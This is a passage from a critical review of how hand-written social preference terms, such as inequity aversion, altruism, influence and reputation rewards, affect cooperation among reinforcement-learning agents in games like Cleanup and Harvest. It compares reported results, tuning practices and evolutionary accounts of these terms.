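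Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time. Agents trained with their reward earned a combined 0.31 per step, compared with 0.18 for agents rewarded with the group's average, 0.14 for inequity-averse agents and 0.12 for selfish ones. Both agents cleaned regularly in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten with inequity aversion and none with the group-average or selfish rewards. Agents rewarded with the group's average cleaned almost as much in total, but one agent did all of it. The advantage was smaller in the ordinary version, where both agents cleaned in six runs, compared with three for inequity aversion.

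In Harvest, agents with the combined preference earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for the group average, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity aversion. The comparison used a single random seed, so chance could account for some of the difference. The paper describes a search for good values of s and ρ but doesn't mention one for the inequity-averse agents' weights, so those agents may have been at a disadvantage. The comparison also used only two agents, which don't have to solve the problem of who should work in a group of five.

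Further runs in Cleanup separated the effects of the two motives. Lowering s, which makes agents more altruistic, increased cleaning, but when s was very small, earnings and work both became very unequal, much as they did among McKee and colleagues' pure altruists. Lowering ρ made earnings and work more equal without changing the total amount of cleaning. In Harvest, nearly all the improvement came from altruism, and ρ made little difference until it was as low as −10.

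Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, pursue a similar aim by building each agent's utility from the logarithms of payoffs. Going from 1 to 2 raises the logarithm as much as going from 10 to 20, so a gain of a given size counts for more when it goes to a poorer agent. As ρ approaches zero, Wei and colleagues' formula approaches the same ranking of outcomes.

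### How far success depends on tuning

Mohamed and colleagues provide the most careful comparison of the three basic formulas. They tuned the weights separately for each game and group size, then retrained agents with the chosen settings on eight new random seeds. The table shows their results for five agents in Cleanup and seven in Harvest. The agents could observe each other's true rewards, and the settings were chosen for the highest total return.

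| Added term | Cleanup, total | Cleanup, poorest agent | Harvest, total | Harvest, poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Prosocial | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Social value orientation (weighted sum) | 1,405 | 5 | 744 | 3 |
| Inequity aversion | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |

In Cleanup, adding any of the terms produced far more apples than adding none, but only inequity aversion left the poorest agent with a reasonable share. Under the prosocial term, the two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning. In Harvest, one prosocial agent collected about 560 of the 657 points.

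Inequity aversion failed badly for Mohamed and colleagues in Harvest, the game in which envy had worked well for Hughes and colleagues. A total of −1,935 is possible only if agents fine each other heavily. The 95 per cent interval is plus or minus 4,576, so a few disastrous runs probably account for most of the loss. The two studies used different learning algorithms and group sizes, and Mohamed and colleagues' agents could see the whole map. It is not clear which of these differences mattered. Still, since the term helped in one study and did badly in the other, its effect is evidently sensitive to details that have little to do with fairness, including group size. In Cleanup, the total for inequity-averse agents fell from 820 with three agents to 345 with seven, even though the researchers had retuned the weights.

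The choice of F, the measure of success, can change which weights look best. Mohamed and colleagues also selected settings by Nash welfare, a kind of geometric mean that is low if any agent earns almost nothing. For the prosocial term in Cleanup, this lowered the total from 1,530 to 1,159 and raised the poorest agent's return only from 0 to 3. Changing F cannot, however, make a formula produce outcomes that none of its weights produce.

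As a control, the same study gave some agents a term based only on their own earnings, which in effect just made their rewards larger. This does not change which policy is best, but it can change how well an algorithm learns. In Harvest, these agents had a total of 302 and a poorest return of 31, both better than with no term, and their Nash welfare was the highest of any agents in the study. Without this control, the researchers might have credited an improvement of that size to concern for others.

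McKee and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, and Mohamed and colleagues all chose weights separately for each game and reported results in that same game. In terms of the optimal reward problem, they tuned each reward for a single environment. Their results show that for many games there is a weight at which a given preference produces cooperation. This is useful to a designer who can tune the weights in the environment where the agents will be used, but it is much weaker evidence that the preference would produce cooperation in a game it had not been tuned for, which is what people usually expect of someone they call fair-minded. A stronger test would choose the formula and weights in one set of games, then measure cooperation in others without changing them.

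Designers could also measure a weight in people instead of searching for it. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, used data from 40 people who chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes for a partner as well as themselves. They estimated how much more a partner's bad result lowered people's happiness when those people, rather than the partner, had made the choice. They then used the estimate, 1.118, as the weight of a guilt penalty for agents in a similar lottery game. The agents chose the safe option 45.9 per cent of the time, close to the 48.4 per cent for people. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, the agents chose it 39.8, 15.0 and 10.1 per cent of the time.

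The match is weaker than it looks. The standard error of the estimate was 7.39, so the data are compatible with any weight from about −13 to 16, including zero. Mehta and Shah trained the agents with only one random seed, so we can't tell whether the difference in results between weights of 1 and 1.118 is due to chance. The units also differ, because the estimate is in happiness points per bad outcome, while the penalty weight multiplies a shortfall in the partner's payoff. Rescaling the happiness ratings from 0–100 to 0–10 would have cut the estimated weight to 0.11 and, judging by the other runs, produced agents that hardly ever played safe.

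## Which hand-written terms do without other agents' rewards?

*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes intrinsic terms as mathematically equivalent to shaping but interpreted as mechanisms inside the agent. Under that interpretation, a term can use only what the agent perceives or remembers, yet most of the social preferences described so far use the other agents' rewards.

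Mohamed and colleagues argue that a reward is an agent's private signal of how good an experience was. People can see a neighbour eat an apple but not how much the neighbour enjoyed it, and rival carmakers have no reason to let their self-driving cars share their objectives. Demir and colleagues call it "a significant limitation" that many existing methods depend on other agents' rewards or actions. The external reading avoids this problem because whoever sets the rewards can have information that the agents lack, as a tax office knows incomes that neighbours do not.

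The objection matters less if agents learn only in simulation. A trained policy acts on its observations and doesn't need a reward once learning has stopped. A developer could therefore train agents with one another's true rewards and then release them where those rewards are hidden, as long as the policies don't take the rewards as inputs. The objection still matters if the agents must keep learning after release, or if a researcher offers the term as a model of a motive a person or animal could have.

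The bonus in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* uses only public information, namely total electricity demand and the price. An agent can use these to identify situations that are cheaper for itself and for everyone else. In a version with four appliances, agents without the bonus tended to settle on the equilibrium that was worse for the group, while agents with it found the best one more often. Cleanup and Harvest have no price, so researchers have had to find other substitutes for other agents' rewards.

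### A reward for influencing others

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) rewards an agent for changing what other agents do. Agent k's reward is a weighted sum of its extrinsic reward and its influence c on the others.

To measure k's influence on another agent j, suppose that j sees k's action before choosing its own. The probabilities of j's actions, given what k actually did, are j's conditional policy. The program then replaces k's action with other actions k could have taken, known as counterfactual actions, and records how j would respond to each. It averages these responses, weighting each one by how likely k was to take that action. The result is j's marginal policy, which describes how j would act without knowing what k had done. The influence reward is the divergence between the two policies,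 added up over all the other agents:

c = Σⱼ Σ p(aⱼ | aₖ) · ln [p(aⱼ | aₖ) / p(aⱼ)]

The inner sum runs over j's possible actions, and all the probabilities also depend on j's situation. This measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more.

Suppose k either walks to the orchard or stays where it is, with equal probability. Agent j goes to the orchard with probability 0.9 if k goes and 0.1 if k stays, so its marginal probability of going is 0.5. k earns a reward of 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37, whichever action it takes. If j ignored k, the reward would be zero.

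Now suppose that k goes to the orchard 90 per cent of the time. The marginal probability that j goes rises to 0.82, which is close to its response when k goes, so k earns only 0.025 for going. It earns 1.24 for staying. Its average reward is 0.9 × 0.025 + 0.1 × 1.24, or about 0.15. This average is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, a standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Jaques and colleagues' proof is short, because mutual information can be written as exactly this average:

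I(Aₖ; Aⱼ) = Σ p(aₖ) · [divergence of j's conditional policy from its marginal policy]

Mutual information is the same in both directions, but c credits the particular action that k took, which should make it easier to learn from. Because c depends on k's current policy, it also changes during training, like the social terms that rely on learned predictions. For example, the same walk to the orchard earned 0.37 in one case and 0.025 in the other.

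The formula does not include j's welfare, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence others in uncooperative ways. In Harvest, for example, an agent can influence its neighbours by driving them off the apples with its fining beam.

### What the influence experiments found

In a simple test of the influence reward, one agent is shut in a box, and the other can either let it out or eat from an endless supply of apples. Agents without the influence reward never opened the box after training. Agents with it opened the box in 88 per cent of episodes, usually within the first few steps. The test favours the influence reward because the most influential action is also the most helpful.

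In Cleanup and Harvest, influence can be harmful as well as helpful. The table gives the final total reward for groups of five agents and the scores that the 2018 inequity aversion study reported for the same games.

| Added term | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
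| Influence estimated from a learned model | 392 | 588 |

In the version described above, influence through actions, the program reads the probabilities directly from the other agents' policies. Those policies are surely as private as the agents' rewards, so the information objection still applies. Influencers must also act first, and they can influence only agents that do not receive the influence reward themselves. The best setting in Cleanup had a single influencer, which moved only when there was an apple to fetch, so agents that couldn't see the orchard could tell from its movements whether apples had grown.

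In the message version, every agent also sends a symbol at each step, and the influence reward trains only the part of the agent that chooses symbols. Listeners still learn to choose actions from extrinsic reward alone, so they should change their plans only when a message is useful to them, which makes harmful influence less likely. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were influenced more also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. However, the agents met repeatedly, so a speaker that sent misleading messages would have lost its influence. In a single encounter, it might have gained by misleading the listener.

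Only the last version needs neither the rewards nor the policies of other agents. Each agent trains an extra network to predict what the others will do next, based on their previous actions and its own view. It then enters its counterfactual actions into this network to estimate its influence. It receives the reward only for influencing agents it can see, because it predicts their actions better.

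This version did better than inequity aversion in Cleanup but worse in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues write that they surpassed the earlier results without using other agents' rewards. That is true of both games, but in Harvest only the versions that used other agents' policies did so. The comparison is also between separate studies, and high totals in Harvest can mislead, because the total rises when one agent never learns to pick apples and the others face less competition. The researchers excluded such runs.

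### Imitation and reputation

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, adapted tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One agent, the innovator, learns from extrinsic reward alone. The others, called imitators, also receive

−(N of the imitator − N of the innovator)²

where N is a fading total of how "nice" an agent's recent actions have been. Suppose the innovator's total is 6 and an imitator's is 2. The penalty is 16 before scaling, and the imitator can reduce it by cleaning more. If the innovator stops cleaning, its total falls and the imitators have a reason to clean less too, which leaves the innovator with fewer apples.

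In one version, the researchers defined niceness by hand, for instance as the amount of waste removed in Cleanup. In the other, each imitator trained a network to predict its own future reward from the innovator's situation and actions. An action counted as nice if it raised this prediction, so the imitator needed only its own reward. The imitator then used the same network to rate its own actions, as if it were the innovator. This works only if the two agents have the same abilities, views and payoffs. In Coins, where each player has its own colour, the researchers had to swap the colours in the innovator's view.

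Groups of one innovator and four imitators earned more than selfish groups in both Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup the learned version came close to the hand-written one. When copies of a trained innovator continued learning in Cleanup without any imitators, cleaning soon declined, because the imitators' responses had been the innovator's incentive to clean.

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) use a term that compares how much agents work instead of how much they earn. It has the same form as inequity aversion but uses totals of cleaning that decay over time. Each unit below the group's average subtracts about 2.7 per step from an agent's reward, while each unit above it subtracts about 0.18. Agents therefore have a much stronger reason to avoid doing less than the average than to avoid doing more.

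The researchers trained 120 agents in each of two conditions and had 120 people play Cleanup in groups of five under both. In the identifiable condition, everyone could follow each player's cleaning. In the anonymous condition, people saw the others as identical figures, and agents registered cleaning only by players within nine squares, so an agent that stayed in the orchard could miss much of the work it was failing to match. People and agents both cleaned and earned more when players were identifiable. Both also took turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories.

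The similarity to people is some evidence that the reputation term models a real motive, although Hughes and colleagues accept that other models might fit the same data. They argue that anonymity should make no difference to agents with inequity aversion, imitation or influence terms, because those terms don't depend on who did what. This is plausible, but they didn't test such agents in the anonymous condition.

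Agents with this term do not need to know anyone's reward, but they do need a count of everyone's cleaning. The environment provides it, much as people in the identifiable condition saw a bar for each player's contribution. The designers also build into the term the fact that cleaning earns a good reputation, so the agents do not have to discover it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation.

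### Judging others by one's own reward

Mohamed and colleagues keep the usual social preferences and replace only the rewards that go into them with estimates. Each agent learns a model that predicts its own reward from its observation, its action and its next observation. It then applies the model to the observations and actions of the other agents. An agent that has eaten apples learns that moving onto one brings a reward of 1, so it estimates that another agent gets 1 for doing the same. The fading totals use these estimates in place of the true rewards. The researchers call the method self-reference and compare it to the way people imagine themselves in someone else's situation.

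If an agent only cleaned, its model would gradually get worse at predicting the reward for an apple. Each agent therefore stores up to 2,048 of its own experiences with a nonzero reward and keeps training its model on them. The social term stays off for the first 20,000 steps so that the model has time to learn.

The researchers tested the estimates in two places. One version adds the social preference to the reward, optionally with a look-ahead. The look-ahead credits each agent with some of the reward it is about to earn, which the observing agent estimates by applying its own critic to that agent's position. An agent that has just cleaned the river then looks less badly off. The other version leaves the reward unchanged and uses the estimates in the coefficient of the policy update. It calculates how much better each of the other agents did than the observing agent's critic predicted,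 and gives the observing agent's action some of the credit.

Besides Cleanup and Harvest, the study used a game called Escape Room. At each step, each of five agents stays put, pulls a lever for a reward of −1, or stands at a door. If at least three pull the lever together, every agent at the door receives 10. An episode lasts at most five steps, and the best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Selfish agents don't learn to pull the lever, because doing so benefits only the agents at the door.

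The table compares these methods with agents that know the others' true rewards. It gives total returns averaged over eight random seeds, with the lowest-scoring agent's return in brackets.

| Preference | Source and place | Escape Room | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | −0.3 | 248 (5) | 211 (28) |
| Prosocial | True rewards, in the reward | 17.0 | 1,530 (0) | 657 (1) |
| Prosocial | Estimates, in the reward | 0.0 | 1,512 (0) | −1,604 (−522) |
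| Prosocial | Estimates, in the update | 15.7 | 1,286 (83) | 416 (9) |
| Inequity aversion | True rewards, in the reward | 17.0 | 964 (96) | −1,935 (−771) |
| Inequity aversion | Estimates, in the reward with look-ahead | 17.0 | 1,353 (252) | 271 (0) |
| Inequity aversion | Estimates, in the update | 0.0 | 590 (40) | 212 (27) |

The best place for the estimates depends on the preference. Inequity aversion needs to be in the reward, because in the update a penalty for being ahead largely cancels. In Escape Room and Harvest, the prosocial preference worked better in the update. In Cleanup, moving it there lowered the total somewhat but left the poorest agent with 83 instead of nothing. With the prosocial preference in the reward and no look-ahead, agents in Escape Room never learned to open the door, because they had never opened it and their models had no examples of the reward for leaving.

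Inequity-averse agents in Cleanup did better with estimates of other agents' rewards than with the true rewards, and they shared both the apples and the cleaning fairly evenly. But only the agents with estimates had the look-ahead, which roughly doubled their total. Without it, they would have produced less than the agents that knew the true rewards. With seven agents, though, estimates gave a total of 1,069 even without the look-ahead, compared with 345 for true rewards. The researchers suggest that true rewards make differences between agents look too sharp, but they have not tested this, and the agents with estimates also had different penalty weights from those with true rewards.

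In Harvest, true rewards still produced the highest totals. Prosocial agents earned 657 when the update used true rewards and 416 when it used estimates, although both groups ate their apples about four times later in the episode than selfish agents did. Estimation was harder in this game because the reward model had to rely on image features that the policy had learned for other purposes. The large penalty for being hit by a beam also dominated what the model learned. Despite the higher totals with true rewards, the poorest selfish agent earned more than the poorest agent in any of the prosocial groups.

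Escape Room can be unfair even when agents solve it perfectly, because the same three agents take the penalty for pulling the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues added a record of agents' estimated returns across episodes and used it to reduce the reward of those that had been ahead. With inequity-averse agents, this raised the poorest agent's average return from −1 to 1.27 but lowered the total to 13.1. The agents shared the penalty but did not coordinate. Each pulled the lever at the first step with probability 0.35, so the chance of exactly three doing so independently was 10 × 0.35³ × 0.65², or 18 per cent, which matched the observed frequency.

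### Restricted views and different values

In the main experiments every agent saw the whole map. When each agent saw only a 15-by-15 window, prosocial agents with reward estimates in the update still earned about 1,280 in Cleanup. In Harvest they earned 646, compared with 187 for selfish agents. Inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead earned nothing in Cleanup. Their reward estimates still had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards, but the look-ahead was now wrong about how well placed the other agents were. The same error reduced the total for agents that knew the true rewards from 573 to zero.

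Self-reference estimates another agent's reward correctly only if both agents value the same things equally. To test it on agents with different values, Mohamed and colleagues gave two of the five agents in Cleanup a reward of 2 per apple instead of 1. Each agent still judged the others by its own values. With all three preferences, the poorest agent still did better than when agents knew the true rewards (101 versus 1 with the prosocial preference, and 224 versus 117 with inequity aversion).

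This does not show that misjudging others is harmless. Even in groups that knew the true rewards, the two agents with the higher value ate about as many apples as the others and ended with about twice the return. None of the agents acted on the difference in values, so being unable to see it could not have lowered their returns. A better test would use a preference strong enough to make informed agents respond to the difference. A harder test would reward agents for different events. If one agent were rewarded for cleaning itself, an agent that had only been rewarded for apples could not recognise that from its own experience.

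### What the terms still assume

Mohamed and colleagues write that their agents need only what they could have obtained by watching. This is roughly true when every agent sees the whole map. With the restricted view, an agent receives the other agents' views during training, including parts of the map it can't see itself. Each policy uses only its own observations after training, but during training someone has to collect every agent's observations and actions and pass them on. Eccles and colleagues' imitators also need the innovator's observations and actions. The researchers defend this by citing evidence that people infer such things automatically, but their agents are given the information instead of inferring it. Jaques and colleagues' last version needs less, since its agents learn from their own views and others' actions. Even so, each policy receives the other agents' latest actions,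 including those of agents that are out of sight.

These methods also depend on the agents being alike. An imitating agent rates its own actions with a network trained on another agent's actions, while a self-referencing agent rates other agents with a model trained on itself. Neither method suits the unequal agents that Demir and colleagues study, or mixed groups of people and machines. An influence reward does not require similar agents, but it is not directly connected to anyone's welfare.

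Designers also use other agents' rewards when they choose the weights. Jaques and colleagues picked the settings with the highest total reward for the group, and Mohamed and colleagues used either the total or Nash welfare. In both studies, the agents learned to cooperate without seeing one another's rewards only after a designer who could see them had set the strength of their motives. This does not rule out the internal reading, since hunger is an animal's own drive even if evolution tuned it according to reproductive success, which no animal perceives.

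## What is gained and lost by reading the term as the agent's own drive?

If inequity aversion is a drive like hunger, it should influence what an agent does in games its designer never tuned it for, and it should resemble a motive that people or animals have. Nobody expects this of a number that a programmer added to speed up learning. Experiments can therefore contradict the claim that the term is a drive. That claim also raises questions that don't arise for a training aid, such as where the drive came from and why anyone would build an agent that has it.

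### Three games with a button

The dictator game is one of the experiments behind inequity aversion. One person receives some money and decides how much, if any, to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. A selfish player would give nothing, but Hughes and colleagues cite evidence that most people give between 10 and 50 per cent.

Three small games tested whether the agents would behave similarly. Each game puts two agents in separate rooms. The agents earn reward only by eating apples, and they can affect each other only by pressing a button. An episode ends when no apples are left.

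| Game | Apples at the start | What the button does | Agents that pressed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate apples | All in the left room | The left agent sends its uneaten apples to the right room | Guilty |
| Give apples | Twice as many on the left | The left agent adds apples to the right room and keeps its own | Guilty |
| Take apples | Twice as many on the left | The right agent removes the left agent's uneaten apples | Envious |

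A selfish agent has nothing to gain from pressing any of these buttons, and agents without an added term ignored them. Guilty agents, which lose reward for being ahead, pressed the button even in Dictate apples, where pressing could only leave them with fewer apples. Envious agents, which lose reward for being behind, pressed it in Take apples, although they gained no apples by doing so.

The match with people is only approximate. Suppose someone has an amount of 1 to divide and gives away a share x of less than half. In Fehr and Schmidt's original formula, that person's utility is

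1 − x − β(1 − 2x)

Giving away another 0.1 reduces the giver's share by 0.1 and narrows the gap by 0.2. The giver should therefore give half if β is above 1/2 and nothing if it is below. Offers of 20 or 30 per cent fit neither case, so the formula can explain why people give but not how much. Dictate apples also allows intermediate offers, because the agent sets the share by when it presses. If there are 20 apples and it presses after eating 12, it gives away the other 8, or 40 per cent.

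In the other two games, narrowing the gap carries no penalty, so any positive weight makes pressing the button worthwhile. These are fairly easy tests, because an agent that loses reward for being ahead can be expected to press a button that narrows its lead. They do show that the model's predictions still hold when the agent makes many choices instead of one, the totals fade over time, and the agent learns by trial and error. The comparison would be closer if people had played the same three games.

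### People and agents in the same game

Hughes and colleagues made a closer comparison in their later study of reputation, in which people and agents both played Cleanup. They chose reputation because an experimenter can manipulate it by giving all the other players the same colour, so that participants can't tell them apart. An experimenter can't switch off a participant's sense of fairness in the same way. The proposed drive is based on competitive altruism, the theory that people try to appear more generous than their peers. Generosity requires sacrifice, so it signals a person's worth as a partner, much as a large tail signals a peacock's quality as a mate.

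If people clean for their reputation, they should clean less when they are anonymous. Both the people and the agents did clean less when anonymous. The experiment could have contradicted this prediction, so its result is better evidence for the drive than the button games are.

The similarity in how people and agents shared the work is weaker evidence. Both took turns cleaning the river, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easy to learn. When a player leaves the river, apples soon become scarce unless someone else goes, so the others learn when to go. Five players exploring at random would hardly ever each keep to a separate stretch, so they would have little chance to discover that dividing the river into territories also works. This explanation does not involve reputation, so agents that cleaned for some other reason might also take turns.

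Hughes and colleagues' term is never positive, and by the end of training it is small compared with the reward from apples. They conclude that it is not a pure taste for altruism and works more as a nudge that helps the group discover cleaning. That sounds more like a training aid than a motive, but the penalty could also be small because it still motivates the agents. An agent that cleans as much as the average receives no penalty, and it may keep up with the average precisely to avoid one, just as a fine can deter speeding without anyone having to pay it. Removing the term after training would help to separate the two possibilities.

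### Taking the drive to other games

*Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* defines intrinsic motivation as general, meaning that an agent computes it from its own experience without prior knowledge of task-specific factors. Social value orientation comes close to meeting this definition because its formula uses only the agent's reward and the others' reward. The reputation term does not, because it refers specifically to cleaning.

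A general formula can be moved to a new game without rewriting it. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, did this with the weighted-sum version, in which an agent learns from cos θ times its own reward plus sin θ times the others' average. They trained agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° in three games. In each game, two players walk around a map collecting cooperative and defecting resources. When they meet, the proportions they carry determine their payoffs, based on one of these tables:

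| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

In all three games, agents with larger angles behaved more cooperatively, while four agents without the term behaved similarly to one another. The pattern also held in a five-player game where players eat mushrooms, some of which reward only the eater and some of which reward the other players. The researchers used the same four angles in every game and added an agent at 90° for the mushroom game. This is some evidence that a preference can work in games it was not tuned for, although the agents learned each game from scratch.

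The same angle can produce different behaviour in different games. An angle of 60° is equivalent to adding tan 60°, or 1.73, times the other player's reward to the agent's own. Call this weight w. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator is better when 3 + 3w > 5, and cooperating with a defector is better when 5w > 1 + w. Any w above 2/3 satisfies both, so the 60° agent should always cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating with a defector yields 2w and defecting yields 2 + 2w, so no positive weight makes cooperation worthwhile. An agent with a fixed concern for others should therefore cooperate unconditionally in the Prisoner's Dilemma but only with cooperators in the Stag Hunt, whereas an agent following the rule "always cooperate" would cooperate unconditionally in both.

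### Meeting new partners

Madhushani and colleagues then trained one new, selfish agent with this varied group and another with a group of selfish agents. Both then played with partners they had never met, including some that always cooperated, always defected or played tit-for-tat. In each test, scores run from 0 for the worst type of agent to 1 for the best.

| Game | Trained with varied partners | Trained with selfish partners |
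|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 |

Varied partners helped a little in the Stag Hunt, where the new agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. They made almost no difference in the mushroom game and made results somewhat worse in the other two. Each type of agent had only three training runs, so the small gains could be due to chance. In a variant that also included earlier, less skilled versions of the partners, training with selfish agents gave a clearly better score in the mushroom game (0.846 versus 0.764).

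The agent that met the strangers had no social preference of its own, so the experiment tests whether social preferences produce useful training partners. The internal reading depends more on whether a prosocial agent itself gets on well with strangers, which is a separate question.

### Does the drive assume what it should explain?

Many researchers want to know how cooperation can arise among individuals who care only about themselves. Du and colleagues trace this aim to economics and to a preference for simple explanations. If a modeller gives agents a concern for others and they then cooperate, the concern explains why they cooperate, but the modeller still hasn't explained where it came from.

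Hughes and colleagues object on these grounds to rewarding every agent with the group's total reward, which they write "assumes away the problem of emergent altruism". Inequity aversion is a weaker assumption, because each agent still has its own interests and experiments with people independently support the model. But they too set the weights by hand, and they left open whether inequity aversion could evolve.

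Wang and colleagues took up this question with a population of 50 agents that played Cleanup and Harvest in groups of five. Each agent's intrinsic term was the output of a very small neural network that received everyone's running totals, listed here as e:

u = v₁ · max(W₁·e + b₁, 0) + v₂ · max(W₂·e + b₂, 0)

For two agents, this formula includes inequity aversion as a special case. One unit can measure how far the agent is behind (with v₁ = −α) and the other how far it is ahead (with v₂ = −β). The network could also represent many other preferences. Simulated evolution copied, with small random changes, the networks whose agents earned more extrinsic reward, so a network could not spread just by giving its agent a large intrinsic reward.

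The researchers varied who played with whom and whose success counted:

| Reward networks | Grouping | Success of a network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | | About 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| None | Cooperators together | | No better |
| One per agent | Random | That agent's return | No better in Cleanup, somewhat better in Harvest |
| One per agent | Cooperators together | That agent's return | Very high |
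| One shared by the group | Random | The whole group's return | As high, and similar to hand-tuned inequity aversion |

In Harvest, a group gets a total of 400 by eating all the apples as fast as it can. Grouping cooperators together didn't help without reward networks, presumably because agents that learn only from their own apples stop cleaning no matter which agents they are grouped with.

### Why the grouping matters

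The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 shows why cooperative reward terms don't evolve without this help. Suppose that some inherited reward terms lead to cooperation and others to defection, and that a fraction p of the population cooperates. If agents meet at random, cooperators earn 3p on average and defectors earn 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p. Defectors always earn 1 more on average, so their reward terms spread.

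Now suppose that each agent meets its own kind with probability r and otherwise meets a random partner:

cooperators earn 3r + 3(1 − r)p

defectors earn 1 + 3(1 − r)p

Cooperators do better if r is above 1/3. This follows from Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology, which holds that altruism spreads if r times the benefit to the recipient exceeds the cost to the altruist. Here the benefit is 3 and the cost is 1. Sorting agents by how cooperative they have been raises r, but it requires a reliable record of their behaviour. Giving a whole group the same reward network raises r to 1.

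Du and colleagues describe the result as expected, because biologists have known since Darwin that selection on individual success does not by itself produce altruism. Evolving a shared network is a form of group selection, in which traits spread because groups that have them do well. The reward networks are selected by the group's total, which Hughes and colleagues refused to put into the agents' rewards. Wang and colleagues therefore show that a social drive can evolve without anyone choosing its formula, but not that it can evolve from individual self-interest.

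This is a reasonable answer if something similar happens in the world. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shared network could represent a cultural norm, which spreads when the groups that hold it prosper. However, a real group can contain people who ignore the norm and benefit from others following it, which cannot happen in the simulation because every member of a group has the same network.

The evolved networks are weaker evidence for guilt and envy in particular. In Cleanup, one of the two units had almost no effect, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough for agents to find others' rewards rewarding. The weights on the running totals were positive in both games, so neither unit subtracted one agent's earnings from another's, as inequity aversion does. The preference that evolved in Cleanup seems closer to the prosocial term. In Harvest, both units mattered and had opposite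 signs, which may have discouraged overharvesting.

The weight on other agents' rewards could also come from kinship. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) gives each agent a string of genes and adds up everyone's rewards, weighted by how similar their genes are to the agent's own. Agents with the genes 1111 and 1110 match in three places out of four, so each would add 0.75 times the other's reward. That weight is well above the 1/3 needed to make cooperation the better choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Relatedness now determines the weight, so it doesn't have to be found by trial and error. But the designers still wrote the formula, and it explains kindness to relatives better than kindness to strangers.

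Evolution can produce more than one drive in the same species. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), simulated prey inherited reward weights for predators and for other prey, and two lineages came to coexist. One had mostly positive weights for predators and relied on living in larger groups, while the other reacted more strongly to predators and escaped individually. A modeller who writes a single reward formula for the whole species could miss this split.

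### Would an owner want the drive?

Mu and colleagues distinguish a planner, who designs rewards to make the whole group better off, from a participant, who designs an agent to do well against others and avoid being exploited. Most work on social preferences takes the planner's view, but an owner who sends an agent into a market or onto a road is a participant.

Suppose two owners each decide whether to give their agent half of the other's payoff as an added reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, an agent with this term always cooperates and an agent without it always defects. Leaving the term out raises an owner's payoff from 3 to 4 if the other owner includes it, and from 0 to 1 if the other owner also leaves it out. The owners are therefore in the same dilemma the term was supposed to solve for their agents.

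Experiments suggest that such exploitation could happen in practice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Madhushani and colleagues' selfish agent learned to defect against all its partners, because defecting is the best response to someone who always cooperates. Guilty agents could also be exploited in Cleanup. Mu and colleagues report that people cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine than with another person, and exploit it more.

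A conditional preference is less risky. With β above 1/4, an inequity-averse agent does better by cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector. If it knows its partner is selfish, it defects and earns 1, as a selfish agent would. If it knows its partner is also inequity-averse, the two can cooperate and earn 3 each. The owner then loses nothing by including the term and may gain from it.

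This depends on the agent recognising whom it faces. With α = β = 0.5, it will cooperate with any partner it believes is more than 75 per cent likely to cooperate, and it earns 0 if that partner defects. An owner therefore needs an agent that judges its partners well, and partners that cannot easily pretend to share the agent's preference.

The problem disappears if one owner runs all the agents, as a company might run a fleet of delivery robots, because exploitation then only moves reward within the company. It also does not affect using reward terms to model people, because people did not choose their motives by calculating which ones would benefit them.

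### The meaning of "intrinsic" in psychology

Inequity aversion also fits the psychological meaning of "intrinsic" poorly, because the agent cleans the river for the sake of a consequence rather than for the activity itself. Mu and colleagues nevertheless use the psychological definition and list inequity aversion, altruism, social influence and reputation as examples.

*An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives a stricter definition, under which an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest comes mainly from comparing information, regardless of what the information means. Curiosity about surprising images qualifies. A penalty on unequal earnings fits less well, because it matters very much that the numbers it compares are earnings. The bonus for influencing others comes closer, because its formula compares probabilities in the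 same way whatever the actions are.

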